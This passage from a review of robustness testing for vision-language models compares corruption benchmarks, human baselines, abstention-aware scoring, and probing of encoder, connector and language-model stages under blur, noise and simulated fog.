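The paper's explanation is that the encoder is a transformer, a type of network that favours broad shapes over fine detail. This would explain why JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, does little harm. The paper uses the same preference to explain why impulse noise is so harmful, but an encoder that suppresses fine detail should also suppress fine noise. The explanation remains speculative because the paper tests only one model and does not vary fine and coarse detail separately.

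In VLM-RobustBench, the loss also depended on the task. On MMBench, the average loss was largest for questions about image style and attribute comparison (5.3 points each). On MMMU-Pro, it was largest for art (4.8 points).

### MLLM-IC: nine groups of deformations

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu et al., 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark that combines 40 image deformations with 34 model capabilities. Where a deformation setting has no natural maximum, the highest of its five severity levels is the strongest at which people can still recognise the image.

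The appendix to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* reports results for 11 models on a smaller set, with 50 questions per capability. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They averaged 65.0% on clean images.

| Group | Average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1% | 9.9 |
| Compression | 56.2% | 8.8 |
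| Texture changes, such as sharpening | 56.7% | 8.3 |
| Noise | 58.0% | 7.0 |
| Local changes of shape | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| Weather | 61.9% | 3.1 |
| Colour | 63.2% | 1.8 |
| Geometric | 63.9% | 1.1 |

Geometric deformations did the least harm here, which agrees with VLM-RobustBench better than the two benchmarks' summaries suggest. The geometric group here contains only changes that transform the whole picture in the same way. VLM-RobustBench's rotations, shears and perspective changes also had fairly mild effects. Its elastic warping belongs with the local changes of shape.

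MLLM-IC and VLM-RobustBench differ more on compression, which is among the most harmful groups of deformations in MLLM-IC and nearly harmless in VLM-RobustBench. MLLM-IC probably uses much stronger compression, since its severity rule allows damage up to the point where people would no longer recognise the picture.

Blur also affects some skills more than others. As blur increased from severity 1 to severity 5, DeepSeek-VL's accuracy fell by 25% on recognising objects and their parts and by 17% on spatial questions.

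### Do compressed models suffer more?

Developers shrink models to run on phones and other small devices, either by using fewer parameters or by storing each parameter with less precision. Erol (March 2026) tested whether shrinking makes models more sensitive to blur, using SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stored at four bits per parameter. Erol took 100 items that both models had answered correctly on clean images and applied a Gaussian blur roughly equal to severity 2 in ImageNet-C.

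Each model lost three points, which on 100 items means three wrong answers. The reported significance test (p = 0.68) is consistent with the two models failing on six different items. Three failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, so one model could be much more fragile than the other without the test detecting it.

Two further comparisons also rest on a handful of answers. Storing the 7-billion-parameter model at four bits added three points to its loss, which suggests that low precision makes a model more sensitive to blur. SmolVLM2 lost three quarters as much as an uncompressed Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, so the smallest model was not the most fragile. Because the test used only items that the models had answered correctly at first, it also could not record wrong answers that became right. Erol presents the figures as a description of this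 pair of models. Because the two differ in size, precision and design at once, the figures do not show what compression does in general.

### What goes into the average

The nine models in VLM-RobustBench lost an average of about 2.5 points on MMBench across all 133 settings. Upsampling and elastic warping make up only six of those settings but account for about a quarter of the total loss. Without them, the average loss would be about 2.0 points. Of VLM-RobustBench's 49 deformations, ten change colour or tone, which is mostly harmless, and five are blurs. ImageNet-C has 15 deformations, four of which are blurs, so an average over its deformations gives blur more than twice the weight it would have in VLM-RobustBench.

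The average loss in MLLM-IC depends heavily on which deformations are included. With groups weighted equally, the same models lose an average of 7.2 points on blur, compression, noise and weather, but only 2.4 points on occlusion, weather, colour and geometric changes.

The choice can also change which model looks more robust. GPT-4o lost more than DeepSeek-VL under blur (16.9 points against 11.4) but less under noise (6.6 against 9.7). A benchmark with several kinds of blur would therefore favour DeepSeek-VL, and one with several kinds of noise would favour GPT-4o. Both averages would be correct for their own mix of damage. Someone choosing a model for shaky phone photographs needs the result for motion blur, along with the blur's strength in pixels and the image size.

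## Limits of answers and captions as yardsticks of robustness

Even when a study reports the deformation, its strength and the image size, a drop in score measures lost perception only if the reference answer or caption is still correct for the altered image. Some deformations change the correct answer, and others remove the evidence needed to answer. In either case, a model can lose points for a response that a careful person would also give.

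### When the deformation changes the right answer

If a researcher mirrors a photograph of a cat to the left of a cup but keeps the original reference answer, "left", a model that correctly answers "right" is marked wrong, while one that still answers "left" because it cannot tell left from right, or is guessing from the question, is marked correct.

Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answer formats fixed when they flipped images and inverted colours. If a model sees perfectly well but loses the point wherever the answer has changed, its drop is roughly

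$$\Delta \approx a\,q$$

where $a$ is its clean accuracy and $q$ the share of questions whose answer changes. The nine models averaged 88% on clean MMBench images. For changed answers to account for the whole 6.9-point loss under mirroring, $q$ would have to be about 8%, or 68 of the 869 questions. For inverted colours or a vertical flip, it would have to be about 100 questions. Many questions have nothing to do with direction or colour, so changed answers probably explain only part of each loss, but someone would have to count the affected questions to find out how much.

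The same problem could affect training. Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers include flipped images in their training data. If developers did so without updating the answers, they would teach models to ignore the difference between left and right.

The table shows how a researcher could repair the reference in some common cases.

| Deformation | Question | Effect on the reference | Repair |
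|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | Is the cat to the left of the cup? | The opposite answer becomes right | Swap left and right |
| Inverted colours | What colour is the table? | Another colour becomes right | Ask people about the altered image |
| Greyscale | What colour is the table? | The evidence disappears | Drop the question or accept "I can't tell" |
| Blocks over the image | What animal is on the table? | The evidence disappears if a block covers the cat | Compare the positions of block and cat |
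| Artificial snow | What is the weather like? | "Snowy" becomes defensible | Accept both answers |

Inverting an image's colours can make questions about colour ambiguous, even for people. Someone who recognises a photographic negative can work out that a bluish table is really brown, so the right answer depends on whether the question is about the picture or the table.

Human checkers judged that 99% of Qiu and colleagues' altered images still matched their captions, but the study included no flips or inverted colours. A caption can also match an altered image that no longer shows enough for someone to write that caption from it.

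### When the evidence is gone

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, studied this loss of evidence with simulated fog. They took 1,000 COCO photographs, estimated the distance of every point in them, and added fog that thickens with distance. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

$$t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

where $z$ is the object's distance and $V$ the visibility, both in metres. At a distance equal to the visibility, 2% of the light gets through. The researchers drew a red box around one object in each foggy picture and asked five small open models which of four things it was.

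For an object 13.8 metres away, the median scene depth, $t$ is 42% at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness. When visibility is 7.8 metres, a black surface and a white one at the median depth differ by about an eighth of a level, and rounding erases the difference. A wrong answer about such an object is therefore not evidence of poor robustness. When visibility is 15.6 metres, the surfaces differ by about four levels, a difference that is faint to the eye but that software could amplify.

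An image can therefore be too damaged for people and still contain usable information. The models' accuracy stayed close to its level on clean images down to a visibility of 62.5 metres. It fell to 28–41% at 7.8 metres, where some nearer objects were still visible, and to 24–31% at 1.95 metres, about the same as with a blank grey image. Fauzan and Surya did not test people, so the results do not show where human sight would have failed.

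### How people do on damaged images

Li and colleagues tested only five people. The participants first studied examples of all 33 deformations in R-Bench, then answered its questions and wrote captions in random order. The team left out the highest and lowest results and averaged the rest.

| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.909 | 0.735 |
| Free answers | 0.678 | 0.712 |
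| Captions | 0.425 | 0.414 |

People led by 17 points on multiple choice. That lead would be 13 points using GPT-4o's average of 0.777 on the same task in the benchmark's main results.

Li and colleagues attribute the low human score on free answers to the openness of the questions. When asked what is on the table, one person may write "a cat" and another "a pet", but the reference answer includes only one of them. The human caption score fits this explanation. If people match fewer than half of the reference points, GPT-4o's 0.414 is already close to what a good general description would get, and the low starting level of R-Bench's caption scores does not indicate poor vision.

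But Li and colleagues also state that people's answers about the clean images almost always match the references. If so, the human score on free answers would have started near 1, and the damage would account for most of the fall to 0.678. Human scores on the clean images would show which of the two explanations is right, but the paper does not report them.

The human scores also stay flat across severities, at 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 for low, middle and high, although R-Bench defines high severity as enough to mislead people. The practice with examples may have helped, or the high-severity photographs may have been easier to begin with. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.644 to 0.604 on the same photographs. R-Bench's use of different photographs at each level is a weakness, but the human scores partly make up for it because they suggest that harder photographs did not cause GPT-4o's decline.

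With human scores for both versions of each image, a researcher could subtract the loss that people suffer too:

$$D = (M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{deformed}}) - (H_{\text{clean}} - H_{\text{deformed}})$$

where $M$ is the model's score and $H$ the human one. If blur lowers a model from 90% to 60% and people from 95% to 70%, only five of the model's 30 lost points are beyond the human loss. Subtraction also removes the effect of answers that the deformation has changed, provided that the people answered the question about the altered picture and the old reference marked them wrong as well.

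### Human scores depend on how people view the image

A human baseline is hard to interpret without a description of how researchers obtained it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

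The team then measured how much such details matter. In the main experiment, 120 people answered two-option questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. They saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 people who took part online.

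| Condition | Time with the image | Question shown first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% |

Guessing between two options is right half the time, so raw scores understate the difference between conditions. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it for about 34% of the questions after a glimpse and 62% under guided search. On one benchmark, RealWorldQA, the raw scores differed by 24 points between the best and worst conditions.

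Which models counted as better than people also depended on the condition. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had a glimpse, but only six beat those who searched with the question in mind. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%.

People can do better than they did under guided search. On V*, a benchmark of small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but people under guided search scored 60.6%. The experiment showed images at most 6.7 inches wide and did not allow zooming. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models that process the image and question together answered correctly, while at most two of about five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard reference, with zoom or full resolution for questions about detail.

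All the images in HumanVQA were undamaged, so its scores cannot serve as a baseline for deformed images. Viewing conditions probably matter more when images are damaged. Image width changed accuracy by only 2.7 points in the study, but a small display averages away fine noise, just as a model does when it shrinks a large photograph. A study of noisy images could therefore make people look more robust by showing them smaller pictures.

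HumanVQA also compares which questions people and models get wrong. If a model in a robustness test fails on the same blurred pictures as most people, a likely cause is that the pictures show too little, but if it fails on pictures that almost everyone can read, the problem is more likely in the model. People under guided search agreed fairly well with one another (0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the closest match between a model and any group of people was about 0.4.

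### When "I can't tell" is the best answer

Fauzan and Surya note that the photographs in VizWiz, which blind people took to ask about their surroundings, are often of poor quality and often do not contain the answer to the question. Someone asking what is in a tin of food needs to know if the label is out of focus, so that they can take another photograph. A confident guess could lead them to open the wrong tin.

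Because standard scoring gives "I can't tell" the same zero as a false answer, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it cannot see. A scoring rule can change this by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays only when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

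Under the usual rule, $c = 0$, a model should always answer, but with $c = 1$ it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Fauzan and Surya tested whether models would abstain if given the chance. They added a fifth option, which was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" in one run and "I don't know" in another. The table shows the results in fog with 7.8 metres of visibility. Accuracy and both kinds of confidence come from the run without a fifth option.

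| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen option | Average stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 97% | 85% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 0.39 | – | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 92% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 95% | 88% |

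Four of the five models were far too confident when they had to choose among the four objects, but nearly always picked "too unclear" when that option was offered. Their accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility between 12.1 and 14.1 metres. The probability of their chosen option never fell halfway to chance, even at 1.95 metres, a visibility at least 6.2 times lower. A test that offers only the four objects would make these models seem unable to detect the fog, even though they respond to it when the prompt allows it.

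The wording matters, most of all for Qwen3-VL-2B, but the format matters even more. When the question was "Is the object inside the red box a car?", the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of the foggy pictures at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog they answered "No" almost every time. Because "No" was right for half of the questions, a yes/no test would give them 50% for pictures in which they could see nothing.

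### The cost of abstaining too often

Abstention rates, like accuracy, should be compared with a baseline on clean pictures. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clean pictures, although it identified 85% of the objects when it could not abstain. Its 100% abstention rate in fog therefore shows almost no reaction to the fog.

The other models also abstained on pictures in which they could identify the object. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 74% of the time when it had to choose an answer. Allowing for lucky guesses, it could identify the object in about 65% of the pictures, yet when it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 64% of them. It must therefore have abstained on at least 29% of the pictures despite being able to identify the object.

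Under ordinary scoring, the option to abstain would lower the model's score from 74% to at most 36%. Even if all its remaining answers were right, abstaining so often would improve the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. At 7.8 metres, the break-even penalty falls to 0.6 times that credit. Whether the model is too cautious at a given visibility therefore depends on the use. The same caution may be sensible for reading a medicine label but annoying for sorting holiday photographs.

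In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) had models from 2024 and 2025 sort 1,000 ImageNet photographs into ten categories under noise, blur and other damage. One version of the prompt told the models to return "unknown" if an image was ambiguous. With this instruction, the models abstained more as the damage increased, and their accuracy on the images they did classify was much higher than without the instruction.

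Accuracy on the answered images can rise because a model answers very few, so reports need to give both accuracy and the share of images answered. In another of Wang and Nalisnick's tests, models had to classify 1,000 images of heart traces as normal or abnormal and reject 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but they made up only 36% of the images it rejected, so it must also have rejected about 890 of the 1,000 heart traces.

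The results also did not carry over to photographs of galaxies that human volunteers had found ambiguous. Accuracy dropped as volunteers disagreed more, but the option to abstain barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise the ambiguity.

Abstention is hard to study when a model already behaves poorly on clean images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) gave three models the option to abstain on radiology images, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Ovis abstained on at least 98.6% of the clean images in two of the three datasets, and LLaVA-Med was almost never confident. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers for the rest of the study.

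Hao and Floresca then damaged the images that MedGemma had answered correctly, in steps from clean to completely black. They identified the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always naming the most common class. At that step, MedGemma still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the damage was noise or blur. Hao and Floresca count these answers as mirages even when they are correct, so the rate may include some images that still showed enough to answer the question.

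### Vaguer answers and varied captions

A model can also give less specific answers when images are poor. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a model from the Claude family named the exact bridge in a clean photograph of Kyoto and stated 90% confidence. With mild blur it answered only "Kyoto, Japan" (80%), and under heavy blur it ended with "Lake" (60%). "Kyoto, Japan" is true and the falling confidence is appropriate, but an exact-match rule with the bridge as the reference would score every later answer zero.

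*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that many answers stayed the same through seven levels of blur, even when object outlines had become indistinguishable. The three models tested, two Qwen and one LLaVA, did not consistently abstain or report that the image was unreadable. Any test that rewards consistent answers would score these unchanged answers favourably.

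Captions have no fifth option, but their variety can reveal uncertainty. Wang and Nalisnick had each model write 20 captions of the same image with random word choice, and calculated

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of captions}$$

Diversity rose as the damage got stronger and was higher for the images that a model later refused to classify. The measure needs no reference captions, so it avoids the problem of outdated references. However, a model that writes "a blurry picture" 20 times would have zero diversity, as would one that describes the cat perfectly 20 times. Diversity also stayed flat for the ambiguous galaxies.

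### Text does not show where the failure occurs

A model that calls a cat a dog gives the same written answer whether the image encoder failed to capture the cat's features, the connector passed them on badly, or the language model failed to use them.

*Response Wide Shut?* tests these stages separately. The researchers averaged the features at each stage into one list of numbers per image and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the object's category from it. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the classifier was not just memorising the training data. The table shows accuracy on photographs of common objects, first for clean images and then as an average over several kinds of noise, blur and snow.

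| Model | Encoder | Connector | Language model's features | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

InstructBLIP is the clearest case of hidden damage. The probe on its language model's features lost 4.5 points, but its written answers lost only half a point. BLIP-2's answers did not get worse, but only 38% of them were right to begin with, so they depended little on the encoder's output. For LLaVA-NEXT, most of the encoder's loss showed up in the answers. Answers understated the damage mainly in models that also made poor use of clean images.

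If the team trained the probes only on clean images, a drop in their accuracy might mean that damage to the images had moved the information to a part of the representation that the probes did not use. Training a second set of probes on damaged images would test this.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses. On questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, the probe on the encoder of the larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 50.5%, while the model's written answers scored 74.0%. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, and the smaller version's language model scored about 26% on these questions without an image. The encoder's output must therefore contain more about position than the probe could read, although the researchers blame the encoder for the weak spatial results. Perhaps the probe missed this information because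 averaging the features over the whole picture blurs where things are.

Users see only the response, so if the answer is right, a change in the encoder's features doesn't matter to them. *Response Wide Shut?* describes the response as the default way to use these models. This is a good reason to test the response when choosing a finished product, but such tests are less helpful to developers, who need to know which part to improve.

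Robustness that comes from ignoring the image can also disappear when a developer replaces the language model. On photographs of dog breeds, the accuracy of LLaVA-NEXT's written answers rose from 31.0% to 49.4% when the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, while the accuracy of the probe on the encoder stayed at about 90%. The larger model made better use of much the same visual information, so its accuracy could fall further if blur damaged that information.

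### Simulated damage and real camera faults

Most robustness studies alter good photographs with software. R-Bench also includes faults that arise in front of or inside the camera, and Li and colleagues found that most models scored lower on these than on simulated damage from later stages. They attribute the lower scores to training data with many compressed and partly masked pictures but few with real capture faults.

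The human results weaken this conclusion because people also scored lower on real faults. GPT-4o averaged 0.575 on the two capture stages and 0.636 on the five later ones, a difference of 6.1 points. People averaged 0.614 and 0.690, a difference of 7.7 points.

Part of the reason may be that the photographs with real faults and those with simulated faults also differ in their scenes and questions. To collect real faults, the team drove a robot with a single camera through rooms, streets and garages, and kept only pairs of pictures that differed enough. Software can add simulated faults to any photograph from an existing benchmark.

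Of R-Bench's seven groups of image faults, the one covering harsh or very dim light, obstacles and a shaking camera had the widest gap between GPT-4o, which scored 0.533, and people, who scored 0.629. On the other capture faults (motion blur, lens blur and low resolution), GPT-4o did better than people, at about 0.65 to 0.59, if every fault counts equally in the averages. A general statement about "real-world damage" would hide this difference.

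Simulated fog can differ from real fog in kind as well as in strength. The fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance, so it obscures near objects as much as distant ones. Fauzan and Surya found that its five severities reduce contrast about as much as fog with visibilities from 110 metres down to 55 metres. All five models stayed within five points of their clean accuracy at these settings, so a benchmark that used only these would rate them as robust to fog. The same models failed in distance-based fog at shorter visibilities.

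The distance-based fog is still a simulation. It is equally dense everywhere and leaves out the blur that real fog causes. A program estimated the distances, and if the true distances were half the estimates, the models' performance would fall halfway to chance at about 6 to 8 metres instead of 12 to 16.

A fair comparison of real and simulated faults would need three versions of every scene: a clean photograph, a photograph with a real fault, and a copy of the clean photograph with software damage adjusted to look like the real fault. Any difference in accuracy between the last two would reflect how well the simulation reproduces the real fault, since the scene, the question and the apparent severity of the damage would be the same.

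### What retrieval, detection and probing would add

Other tests avoid some of these problems, each at a price.

| Test | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: find the caption that belongs to the image among many | Little credit for guessing and no need to score new wording | Fine detail, if the wrong captions describe very different scenes |
| Detection: mark where each object is | Separate counts of missed and invented objects, with their positions | Most relations and actions, and objects outside the annotators' list |
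| Probing: read a model's internal features | The stage at which information becomes harder to read | Proof that the model uses the information, and any model whose internals are closed |

A random guess in a retrieval test with 1,000 captions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 for a typical multiple-choice question. But a model may still match a badly blurred image of a cat to "a gray cat sits on a wooden table" if the other captions are about trains and beaches. The test can show that the model no longer recognises the species only if the captions include one such as "a gray dog sits on a wooden table". Models that generate text also have no ready-made similarity score, so a researcher would have to compare the probabilities they assign to each caption, which can favour common phrases.

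Detection usually scores a box by its overlap with the correct one, dividing the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the model's box is the right size but a quarter of its width too far to the left, its intersection over union with the reference box is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. Reference boxes are easy to update after a geometric deformation. For example, mirroring an image of width $W$ moves a point from $x$ to $W - x$, so the swap of left and right can be corrected exactly. However, many vision-language models write a box's coordinates as text, so a formatting error can still look like a failure of vision.

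Probing is most useful when the model also answers an ordinary question about the same images. If a probe can still detect a cat from the encoder's features of a blurred photograph but the model answers "dog", the fault probably lies in the later stages. If the probe fails too, the researcher can train a new one on blurred images. If the new probe succeeds, the features still contain information about the cat in a changed form, and further training of the connector and language model on blurred photographs might correct the answer. If the new probe also fails, the photograph itself may be too blurred to show the cat, which the researcher can check against a human baseline by asking people to identify the animal.
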